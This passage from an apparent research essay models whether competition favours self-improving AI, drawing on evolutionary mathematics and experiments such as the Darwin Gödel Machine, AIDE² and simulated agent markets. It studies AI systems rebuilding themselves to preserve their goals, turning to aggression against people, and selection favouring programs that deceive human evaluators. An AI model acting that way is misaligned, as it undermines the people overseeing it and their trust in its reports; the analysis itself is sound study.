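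Inspection could undermine the restraint it was meant to support. Salib notes that showing code helps only if the other system can understand it. But a system that could read a rival's goals from its weights could probably read its successor's goals too. It would then be more confident that its goals would survive, and if p rose above 0.8, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Checking something simpler, such as whether a rival is using enough compute to train a successor, would be safer.

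In a prisoner's dilemma, checking isn't enough, because each system still gains by breaking the agreement. At 0.9, improving alone is worth 90, which is 10 more than holding back. Each system could give a third party a deposit that it would lose if it improved itself. A deposit worth more than 10 would be enough if the third party caught every violation, but if it caught only half, the deposit would have to be worth more than 20. This also requires a third party that neither system can corrupt or overpower.

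People could make similar commitments to AI systems. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether a powerful system cooperates or turns to aggression depends mainly on what it expects from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. He suggests building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that reduce how much they would gain by successful aggression. The same approach could discourage self-improvement. If people could guarantee a system 95 out of a possible 100 for staying as it is, it would need to be more than 95 percent sure of keeping its goals for self-improvement to be worthwhile. But the guarantee would have to cover whatever the system's rivals might take from it.

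A system can also improve itself by mistake, because it overestimates p. Suppose thirty systems each have a true p of 0.5, so none of them should improve. Each estimates p independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. About one estimate in 44 will be above the threshold of 0.8, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one system improves. If its success leaves the others with the values in the last row of the table, their threshold falls to 0.67, and about 13 percent of estimates will be above that. The first systems to change themselves would tend to be those that underestimate the danger to their goals or never consider it.

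## When selection favours the ability to improve: the mathematics

A system that rebuilds itself usually does worse at first and better later, but systems are copied or culled according to how well they are doing now. Competition might therefore favour systems that put off improving.

### A race between two lineages

Suppose lineages A and B start with equal amounts of compute, and their growth compounds continuously. A grows at 5 percent a cycle and never changes. B spends some of its compute on improvement, so it starts at 3 percent, but its growth rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each cycle. After t cycles, the ratio of B's size to A's is

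exp(−0.02t + 0.0005t²).

| Cycle | A's growth rate | B's growth rate | B's size relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 100% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 82% |
| 40 | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 9% | 182% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 2,009% |

B is furthest behind at cycle 20, when it is about 18 percent smaller than A and its growth rate has just caught up with A's. It reaches A's size at cycle 40 and is 20 times A's size by cycle 100.

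But a developer who compares the two before cycle 40 and keeps only the larger one will scrap B. B also loses if its improvements run out too soon. If its growth rate stops rising at 4 percent, B never catches up, and by cycle 100 it is about a third of A's size. If the rate stops rising at 5.5 percent, B does catch up, but not until after cycle 62. A smaller start also delays B, which would need about 118 cycles to catch up if it began with 1 percent of the total compute instead of half.

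Biologists have a similar puzzle about evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variants. Critics object that a population can't anticipate what will be useful later. *Wanted*, a paper on noise in biological systems, answers that selection can favour evolvability indirectly, because a gene that raises it spreads if the good variants it produces outweigh the bad ones. Similarly, B is ahead at cycle 60 without any foresight, because its earlier improvements are still in its code.

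### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates what selection does to a trait from what happens when the trait passes to the next generation. Let z be any trait, f a system's fitness and f̄ the mean fitness. Let z′ be the average value of the trait among a system's successors. Then

change in the mean of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[z′ − z],

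where Cov is the covariance and the average E counts each parent in proportion to its number of successors.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors. The other term, for transmission, measures how much successors differ from their parents. The derivation starts with the new mean, which is the average of z′ over parents, weighted by their number of successors. Subtracting the old mean, then adding and subtracting the average of z with the same weights, gives four quantities that pair off into the two terms.

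Suppose half the systems in a population spend 10 percent of their compute on improvement and have a fitness of 1.2, while the other half spend 30 percent and have a fitness of 0.8. After selection, the low spenders make up 60 percent of the population, so mean spending falls from 20 to 18 percent. But if every system designs successors that spend 5 percentage points more than it did, mean spending rises to 23 percent, even though selection favoured the low spenders. A rise in self-improvement across an industry is therefore not enough to show that competition favours it.

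The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, stresses that the equation only describes change and assumes nothing about its causes. It holds for learning algorithms as well as for organisms. He also writes the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, each extra point of spending lowers fitness by 0.02 and the variance in spending is 100, which gives the fall of 2 points. If every system spent the same share, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average share, however much improvement helped or hurt.

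Fisher's fundamental theorem, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of f/f̄ with f is the variance of f divided by f̄. If successors have the same fitness as their parents, the transmission term is zero, and

change in mean fitness = Var(f)/f̄.

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. In the example the variance is 0.04, and mean fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. It can keep rising only until every system has the highest fitness present at the start, because the theorem assumes that no new variants appear.

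The theorem holds only if the transmission term is zero or very small. Most DNA mutations make small changes, but a system that designs its own successor can replace nearly everything in one generation. If the redesigned successors in the example were on average 0.1 less fit than their parents, mean fitness would fall to 0.94 despite selection. If they were 0.5 fitter, it would rise to 1.54, but selection would account for only 0.04 of the increase.

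The two-lineage race begins in much the same way. At the start, the average growth rate of A and B together rises by 0.06 points a cycle. B's own improvement contributes 0.05 of this, and selection adds the other 0.01 by making B rarer.

Fisher's own claim was narrower than the version above. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) restates the theorem as covering only the change in mean fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies, while each gene's average effect stays the same. Fisher weighed this gain against the "deterioration" of the environment, which includes other organisms. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), the total change in fitness is usually close to zero. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives a formula for the total change that also includes new mutations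 and selection for intermediate values of a trait.

Much of an AI system's environment consists of other AI systems. If ten lineages share a fixed supply of compute, their average holding can't grow, however capable they all become. Ability can therefore rise for years while mean fitness stays the same.

### How far ahead selection can reach

A modifier is a gene variant that changes the supply of later mutations, much as B's research changes its supply of later improvements. *Mutation-Selection Balance* gives a long-run rule that a modifier that raises the population's eventual mean fitness takes over, even if its carriers start at a disadvantage. Ferrare and Good (2024) point out in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* that such rules assume an infinite population near equilibrium. In a finite population that is still adapting, a variant can take over before its later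 costs or benefits appear.

A modifier is a mutation that changes a lineage's ability to produce beneficial mutations. In calculations for a population that doesn't exchange genes, a new modifier's chance of spreading depends on how many beneficial mutations compete at once. In a very large population many do, so a lineage has to collect several more before it can take over. The ability to produce them then matters a great deal, and a modifier can spread even if it initially reduces fitness by more than a typical successful mutation increases it. When beneficial mutations arise and spread one at a time, a reduction that large will generally stop the modifier.

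Making future mutations more beneficial also helps a modifier much more than making them more frequent. In the model, a fractional increase in the benefit of each mutation can help as much as raising the mutation rate by several orders of magnitude.

However, in Ferrare and Good's analysis, selection can also favour a variant that can never improve again, if its immediate advantage is about 0.4 times the lead that the fittest individuals have over the average. Large populations are better at tolerating a short-term disadvantage for a later gain, but they don't reliably avoid a short-term gain that ruins their long-term prospects.

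Their simulations use populations of 10 million to a billion. The leading AI companies have far fewer lineages, since thousands of agents running the same weights count as one variant. In this respect AI development is closer to the case where improvements spread one at a time, so a lineage that invests heavily in distant gains is more likely to lose. Gene exchange would also separate a modifier from the mutations it produced, much as copying lets a rival use a discovery without paying for the research.

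Software has one advantage here, which appears in the model in Frank's *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024). Frank considers individuals that can put effort into beating their neighbours or into making their group more productive. Competition between groups happens less often than competition within them. At equilibrium, the share of effort that goes into beating neighbours is

(1 − r)/(1 − r + rs),

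where r is the fraction of the variation in this trait that lies between groups, and s is how often groups compete relative to their members. Suppose groups compete a tenth as often. If half the variation is between groups, individuals put 91 percent of their effort into beating their neighbours. If nine tenths of it is, they put in 53 percent. If all the members of a group are identical, r is 1 and they put in nothing.

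Copies of one model are close to that last case. A lineage of identical copies could put its effort into slow improvement without some copies exploiting the rest. It would lose this advantage if each copy could edit itself independently, because the copies would then differ.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris replaces biological mutation with a tree of programs, in which each program branches to the successors it might design. Humans control each program's fitness, measured in compute, but not what it designs. The tree is infinite and never leads back to an earlier program, because the number of possible designs is so large. Even one terabyte of memory could hold any of more than 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion programs, though nearly all would crash or do nothing.

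In each generation, a lineage's total compute is multiplied by the mean fitness of its current members. Harris calls the long-run geometric mean of this multiplier the lineage exponent. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, so it eventually beats a lineage with a constant fitness of 1.9, although the lead switches repeatedly before generation 14. A lineage's share of total compute approaches 100 percent if the rest of the population has a lower exponent.

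For A in the two-lineage race, the exponent is about 1.051. If B's growth rate stops rising at 5.5 percent, B's exponent is about 1.057, so B takes over. B spends 62 cycles behind, but its exponent would be the same if it spent a million. The delay doesn't matter in Harris's model because a lineage can shrink to any fraction of the population and still recover, as long as humans don't set its fitness to zero. A company, by contrast, goes bankrupt if it stays behind for long enough.

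Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Suppose each program can design only one successor, half as fit as itself. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, so fitness falls towards zero. Harris finds it odd that a self-designing AI would build less capable successors, but notes that a temporary loss might be necessary for a later gain.

A different tree supports an argument for self-improvement. The root has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. A lineage that takes one wrong step may have many members for a while, but its share eventually falls to zero. Only the unbroken line of improvements survives, and its fitness approaches 2.

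### When unchanging copies win

Engineers don't usually throw away a program that works. Harris represents this with a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and nearly all the running programs end up with fitness close to that value.

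The proof compares rates of growth. Suppose the limit is 2 and every redesigning program locks a tenth of its successors. The redesigning programs can then multiply by at most 1.8 a generation. Eventually some program reaches a fitness of 1.9, and its locked copies multiply by the full 1.9. Over 100 generations, their number relative to the redesigning programs grows by a factor of more than 200. The same reasoning works for any fitness just below 2.

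The theorem therefore implies that, when fitness has a ceiling, programs that copy themselves unchanged replace those that keep redesigning themselves. This is a problem for the argument that improvers prevail, because selection preserves past improvements but not the tendency to keep improving.

Improvement can continue even late in the process, when nearly every running program is a locked copy. In one of Harris's examples, successive redesigns have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1, and the locked copies are of later and later designs. If a tenth of successors lock, the most common copies are of roughly the 90th design after 1,000 generations and roughly the 190th after 4,000. Yet after 300 generations, fewer than one running program in a billion is still redesigning itself. Harris's mathematics allows shares that small, but a real population might have no redesigners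 left by then.

This result depends partly on defining locking as permanent. Redesigning programs keep losing successors to the locked group and never get any back. If locked programs occasionally resumed redesigning, some redesigners would always remain. A company can also run a million unchanging copies of a product and use the income to pay for one research project. The company as a whole is then improving, even though almost none of its programs are.

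Without an upper limit on fitness, new designs can keep overtaking old copies. Suppose that in the same model each redesign raises fitness by 10 percent and a tenth of successors still lock. The redesigners then settle at about 63 percent of the population, or about 20 percent if each redesign adds 1 percent. Land's claim that a mind devoted to its own intelligence would win depends on unending gains of this sort.

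Even then, most programs may have low fitness. Harris proves that mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but he doesn't know whether the mean can keep falling back. In one of his examples, fitness rises extremely fast along a single line of designs, and most successors are useless. If 10 percent of successors lock and 5 percent continue the line, about 85 percent of running programs have zero fitness at any late time, while the mean goes to infinity.

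His result that selection can favour deception along with ability uses the version with a ceiling, and assumes that a program's compute is the sum of what it gets from each. Suppose a program can get up to 10 units from ability and up to 3 from deception. The highest reachable fitness is then 13, so selection drives both to their maximum. In each generation, honest programs of the highest ability multiply by 10, while equally able programs that are as deceptive as possible multiply by 13. After 20 generations, the ratio of honest programs to deceptive ones is about half a percent of what it was at the start.

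This assumes that deception is always advantageous, which Boudry disputes, and that deception doesn't affect the ability to design good successors. Harris suggests allocating compute by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but they would no longer gain anything by fooling people.

### Three speeds of adaptation

A ceiling on fitness can also move. Lo and Zhao study what happens after the world changes and existing behaviour stops working.

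In their model, each individual in every generation chooses between actions a and b. Action a succeeds with probability p, and b succeeds otherwise. Individuals that choose the successful action have m offspring and the rest have none. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage that always chose a would die out the first time b succeeded. Individuals inherit f, the probability of choosing a, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run if f equals p.

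Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by having any other f:

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage falls about 8 percent further behind the best possible lineage in each generation. The regret formula is also a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing this regret:

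- Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour never changes, and better-adapted lineages gradually replace the others.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, a lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation, and passes on what it has learned.
- Under agent-directed evolution, a lineage first generates several variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, and an evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before.

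In their numerical example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, and the others are still at 0.4. Learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation, and a variant can close up to half of it. The average number of generations needed is:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
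| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage is rare at first. If no individual had the right behaviour, the population could never adapt, because the model has no mutation.

The ranking of long-run speeds holds if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour after the change. In the example, λ has to be above 7.8 percent. The condition is necessary because learning weakens selection. As the old lineage improves, the adapted lineage loses its advantage and stops replacing it, so further progress depends on learning. A population that learns too slowly can therefore eventually adapt more slowly than one that doesn't learn.

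Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each extra variant helps less. If a variant can close at most half the gap, one round of search can't close more than half, however many variants it tries. When variants use resources, a system that adapts with as few resources as possible will stop adding them at some point. Suppose each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, and λ is 10 percent. The system then uses five variants if each can close up to half the gap, three if each can close up to a fifth, and none if each can close only 0.5 percent, so it searches least when the problem is hardest.

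Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of separate populations and don't make the three kinds of evolution compete, but their model still gives a reason why selection might favour learning. After a change, a fixed lineage keeps falling further behind the adapted one, while a lineage that learns soon stops falling behind. Once the learning lineage has adapted, learning doesn't help it until the world changes again, and any drawback of staying able to learn would count against it. In a stable world the result would resemble Harris's, with unchanging copies ahead.

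### Arriving faster at the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that is wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6, but the evaluator gives higher scores to variants closer to 0.7. A lineage that starts at 0.4 passes 0.6 and continues towards 0.7. It covers 99 percent of the distance in about 11 generations with one variant per generation, and in fewer with more variants. Its measured performance improves throughout, but its true regret falls at first, then rises to about 0.023 and stays there.

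That is still better than the 0.081 it started with, so a slightly wrong target can be worth pursuing. Extra search can't remove the remaining error, but in the model natural selection eventually does, because reproduction depends on what really works and the lineage at 0.6 grows slightly faster. If that lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 400 generations to make up half the population. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the longer this takes. If people allotted compute by the evaluator's score instead of by real results, selection would favour the error too.

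### What the models leave out

Both models simplify in ways that affect the argument about competition:

- **Interaction.** Harris leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and programs in his model can't change their plans in response to rivals or people. Lo and Zhao's lineages affect each other's shares only by growing at different rates.
- **Borrowing.** Harris's tree rules out merging code from different lineages, so an inventor's rivals never benefit. In the two-lineage race, if A could copy half of each of B's gains for nothing, B would draw level at cycle 80 instead of 40. If A could copy all of them, B would never catch up.
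- **Better ways of improving.** Lo and Zhao keep the effectiveness of learning and search fixed, so an improved system is no better at making the next improvement. Harris allows programs to become better designers but doesn't predict how fast they would.
- **Hardware.** Neither model includes the price of chips or the years it takes to build a factory. Compute is something that successful programs receive, and no program can invest in making more of it. The models therefore give no direct support to the claim that competition would advance computer hardware.

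The most useful measurement would be how much faster new designs grow than unchanged copies of old ones. Developers could keep several generations of a model available, price each at its running cost, and record how much compute customers buy for each. If the newest design's advantage shrank towards zero with each generation, AI would resemble Harris's case with a ceiling, and unchanging copies should come to dominate. If each new design kept outgrowing the last by a similar or larger margin, lineages that kept redesigning themselves could hold their share.

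Researchers would also need to know how long a lineage must survive before spending compute on improvement makes it grow faster than its rivals. They could record the share of compute each lineage spends on improvement and compare it with the lineage's growth over the next one, five and ten generations. If heavy spenders grew more slowly over one generation but faster over ten, competition would favour them only if developers and investors usually kept a lagging lineage for that long. If spending on improvement rose in every lineage but heavy spenders grew no faster than the others over any period, the rise would come from how people or AI systems design successors, not from selection.

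## What evolving programs and bacteria have done in experiments

Following AI lineages for ten generations would take years, but bacteria and small programs go through thousands of generations in a laboratory. The experimenters also know what determined which bacteria or programs reproduced.

### When copying is all that counts

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies RNA. They then moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this from each new tube to the next. The molecules that had made the most copies by each transfer were the most likely to be in the sample.

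The review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* says that after 74 transfers the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises. Another review, *Protein engineering*, says that it multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. *Viruses and Evolution* says it shrank from 4,217 units to 218, but *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives an original length of 3,300 and a length of 470 for one variant. The virus needed its genes to infect bacteria, but in the tube they only made the molecule slower to copy.

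The RNA did gain an ability when conditions in the tube required one. The group repeated the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three mutations and was more resistant to the chemical.

The ecologist Thomas Ray found something similar in Tierra, a system he built around 1990 in which programs share a block of memory and compete for processor time. His first program was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Shorter programs finished their copies sooner, so they spread. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved, which had no copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. Boudry adds that arms races and parasites of parasites also evolved. The parasites resemble Bostrom's agent, which needs little intelligence because it can get reliable advice from others.

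Small language models have evolved in the same direction. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built models whose only output is a program that constructs and trains the next model. In one lineage, models reproduced according to how accurately they copied themselves and how little computing they used. Over about 300 steps, the computing needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion. In the process, the lineage lost its attention layer, which relates each piece of text to the others and wasn't needed to memorise a single text.

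Hintze also ran a population in which the models that took the least compute to train were the most likely to become parents, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that competition by itself favours intelligence. They do support the idea that it favours a narrower form of self-improvement, since the winners all used fewer resources per copy.

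### Rewards for complex work

Avida is a descendant of Tierra in which programs can earn extra processor time. Each program's share depends on how well it performs logic operations (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024, *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*). In 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. They started with a program that could copy itself but not perform any logic operations, and offered the largest reward for an operation that checks whether two strings of bits match at each position.

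The complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned processor time, but in none of 50 when only the complex operation did. Selection could build up a complicated ability, but only when the steps leading to it were useful in themselves.

An ability to do AI research might evolve in the same way if its earlier stages, such as fixing bugs or speeding up code, earn compute. If only the complete ability earns compute, selection won't help a lineage reach it. A designer could still plan ahead and build it, which no program in Avida could do. The experimenters also chose what to reward, so Avida doesn't show whether a real market would reward the right steps.

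### Selection for future improvement in bacteria

Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing in flasks with little food, freezing samples along the way. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived one of these samples to compare four strains that had once competed. They already knew that two of the strains had gone on to take over the population and the other two had died out.

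Barrick's slides, *Measuring the Effects of Regulatory Mutations on Bacterial Evolvability*, date the rival groups of bacteria to 500 generations into the experiment. At that point, the eventual winners were significantly less fit than the eventual losers. The team then replayed evolution many times from each strain and found that the winners probably prevailed because they had more potential to adapt.

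National Geographic's *Replaying evolution reveals the benefits of being slow and steady* explains that the losers' version of the gene *topA* cancelled out the benefit of a later mutation in another gene, *spoT*. The winners' version worked well with the new *spoT*, so they could benefit from the mutation.

This is the best biological evidence that a lineage can fall behind and still win because it improves more. The clash between the two genes explains why the laggards overtook the leaders. Less fit microbes also usually have more room to improve, which Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) call the "rule of declining adaptability" in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*. That rule could explain why the laggards caught up, but not why they went on to overtake the leaders.

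The winning strains, however, devoted no resources to improving themselves. Their potential came from a mutation that happened to leave later useful changes possible, and they survived only because no one discarded the weaker strains at generation 500.

Some of Lenski's populations later evolved faults in DNA repair that greatly raised their mutation rates. A higher mutation rate produces more useful mutations, but also many more harmful ones. These bacteria don't exchange genes, so a faulty repair gene is inherited along with any useful mutation it causes, and the two spread together. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, which uses genetic data from these populations, notes that biologists still debate whether selection tunes mutation rates to help populations adapt. The faults may have spread only because they were in the same cells as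 a useful mutation.

An experiment by Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the ability to change quickly evolves when experimenters select for it. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, they forced populations of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch back and forth between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch, which let the lineage adapt repeatedly.

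In another of Hintze's experiments, language models passed their weights directly to their offspring and wrote the code that mutated those weights. The experiment had 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and rewarded success at a simple game. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but 12 escaped extinction in the same way. Two stray characters in the code turned the mutation instruction into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this change spread because none of their offspring had a fatal mutation, but their descendants were exact copies and couldn't improve, much like the locked copies in Harris's model.

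Unlike bacteria, software can stop mutating altogether. The result supports Harris's conclusion about unchanging copies, but it is weaker evidence about systems that plan their changes, because the mutations in Hintze's experiments were random and most that had any effect were harmful.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces random mutation with an AI system editing its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

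1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scores on a programming test and agents with few offspring so far.
2. The parent studies the record of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at each task and choosing the best. The language models stayed the same during the runs, and the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7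 Sonnet, for example, the first agent scored 19 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

People chose both tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents couldn't change. The rule rewarded programming, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running a version in which the first agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, so the evolved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. But an agent that was very good at designing successors would still have had few chances to reproduce if it was mediocre at fixing bugs.

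A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to fix this. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the system's creators found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for self-improvement, so they judge an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Of the AI experiments here, this comes closest to rewarding self-improvement itself, but the pressure still comes from people who want better self-improvers, not from competition for resources.

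*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by Weco AI in which one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another agent that does AI research. Each new version attempted a set of research tasks, such as training a model or improving an agent's prompts, on a fixed dollar budget. If its results on hidden data beat the best so far, the first agent edited that version next.

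In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Because the budget was fixed, a version that spent less on each idea could try more of them. The final version stopped sending its whole history to the language model at every step, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Hintze's lineage also became cheaper to run, but AIDE² got better at difficult work because its score depended on that work.

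The engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so being good at rewriting agents didn't help a version, except where the research tasks used similar skills. In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues put an evolved version in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent over three runs each. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the evolved version and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved version got near its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the team calls the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

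So AIDE² made a better researcher, but there is no clear evidence that this researcher was better at improving researchers. AIDE² also had a stricter rule for keeping versions than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel agent scored worse than their parents, and AIDE² would have discarded both.

### Contests between programs and between agents

The agents in these two systems took tests and never interacted. In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors fight directly by sharing a computer's memory and trying to make each other crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise warriors. In each round, it evolved a new warrior to fight all the previous winners. A warrior's fitness was its share of the survival time, so it gained by staying alive and by eliminating others.

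Warriors that evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Between them, they could beat or draw with 96 percent of 294 warriors written by people, but each one alone managed only 28 percent on average. Warriors that evolved against changing opponents became steadily better against programs they had not faced before. Warriors from separate runs also tended to become similar in behaviour, although their code remained different. Competition can therefore produce general ability, at least within one game, if the opponents are varied enough.

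The best warriors tended to be those that started many copies of their own process, because an opponent then had to stop every one. Competition drove the improvement, but the search worked worse when all the candidates competed for a single place. Kumar and colleagues normally let a new warrior replace only one that behaved similarly, which protected unusual designs long enough for them to be improved.

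No warrior could improve the language model that rewrote it. A warrior that was easier to improve might have had better descendants, but it gained nothing from that during a battle.

Markets can select for less ability as well as more. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. They earned money for every answer, and any agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for each token, or piece of text, they produced. A third version used no money and replaced agents at random.

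| What agents paid for | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens used, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Nothing | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The agents didn't know the rules and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned any of this. Charging for tokens favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that don't write out their working make more mistakes. In eight of the market's ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

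Accuracy also rose in the version without money, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. If it is real, about half of the improvement in the first market came from the way the language model rewords instructions, and the rest came from selection. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the markets could not make it more intelligent and could only spread instructions that made more or less use of the intelligence it had.

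Real customers usually notice wrong answers, so the second market resembles a real one only to a limited extent, and most closely where nobody checks the work.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents in a simulation foraged for energy and reproduced without instructions to do so, most of them soon after reaching the 150-unit minimum. The paper interprets this as a sign of an inner drive to reproduce. But the models were trained on a lot of text about living things, so the agents may just have been acting as a forager usually does. In either case, they used their energy to make more agents rather than better ones.

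*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who tended to copy the AI assistant and instructions chosen by more successful users. They played games such as sharing a common resource, and the mix of strategies eventually fluctuated around a stable point. Here too, selection was among existing models.

### A direct test

No system in these experiments could affect its hardware. A Core War warrior could take over more memory but not add any, AIDE² had a fixed budget, and the Darwin Gödel agents ran in sealed environments with time limits. The experiments therefore did not test whether competition would lead AI systems to build better chips.

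These experiments also gave the competitors little choice about how much to invest in improvement. Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, in which 1,000 small neural networks evolved for 6,000 generations, came closest. Each network had to recognise handwritten digits and copy its own genetic code, and its performance on the digits determined how many offspring it had. An inherited setting divided its training between the two tasks, so this split could evolve. A test of the argument from competition would add research as another use of the same resources.

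In Hintze's population with a fixed computing budget, each model got 40 trillion operations. The first model used 15.6 trillion to train itself and the rest to produce 24 offspring, at 1 trillion each. Suppose a model could use 4 trillion for research instead and have 20 offspring. If the research reduced training by 1 trillion operations for all its descendants, and they did no more research, they would have 25 offspring each. The lineage would pull ahead of its rivals after five more generations. If the research saved 4 trillion operations, it would pull ahead after two.

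A single model that does research might not last that long. If each generation has 100 places, filled at random from all the offspring, that model would have about a 43 percent chance of leaving no offspring in the next generation, compared with 36 percent for an ordinary model. The experiment should therefore start with many lineages, with several different levels of resources devoted to research.

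In the full version, each system would inherit a tendency to divide its compute between copying, work and research, and its offspring would vary a little. Work would earn more compute. Research would earn nothing directly, because if the experimenters rewarded it, they would be breeding for it. The experimenters could then change one condition at a time:

- how long a lineage can lag before it loses its compute;
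- whether rivals can copy its discoveries;
- whether research keeps paying or reaches a ceiling;
- whether research can also make later research more productive.

An experiment on hardware could let lineages contribute to a project that increases the supply of compute after ten generations. In one version only contributors would benefit, and in another all lineages would.

Random replacement, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' third version, would show how much research spending changes without selection. If spending rose well above that level while customers paid only for work, competition would be favouring improvers. If spending rose at first but fell to nothing once the systems worked well, the winning lineages would be those that had improved and then stopped.

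## Whether the benefit of research and better chips goes to whoever pays for it

Research can help everyone who uses AI and still be a bad investment for whoever pays for it. Suppose a discovery costs 10 units to make and saves any company that uses it 2 units a period. A company keeps the saving while it is the only one using the discovery. Once its rivals use it too, competition forces them all to cut prices, and the saving goes to customers from the next period.

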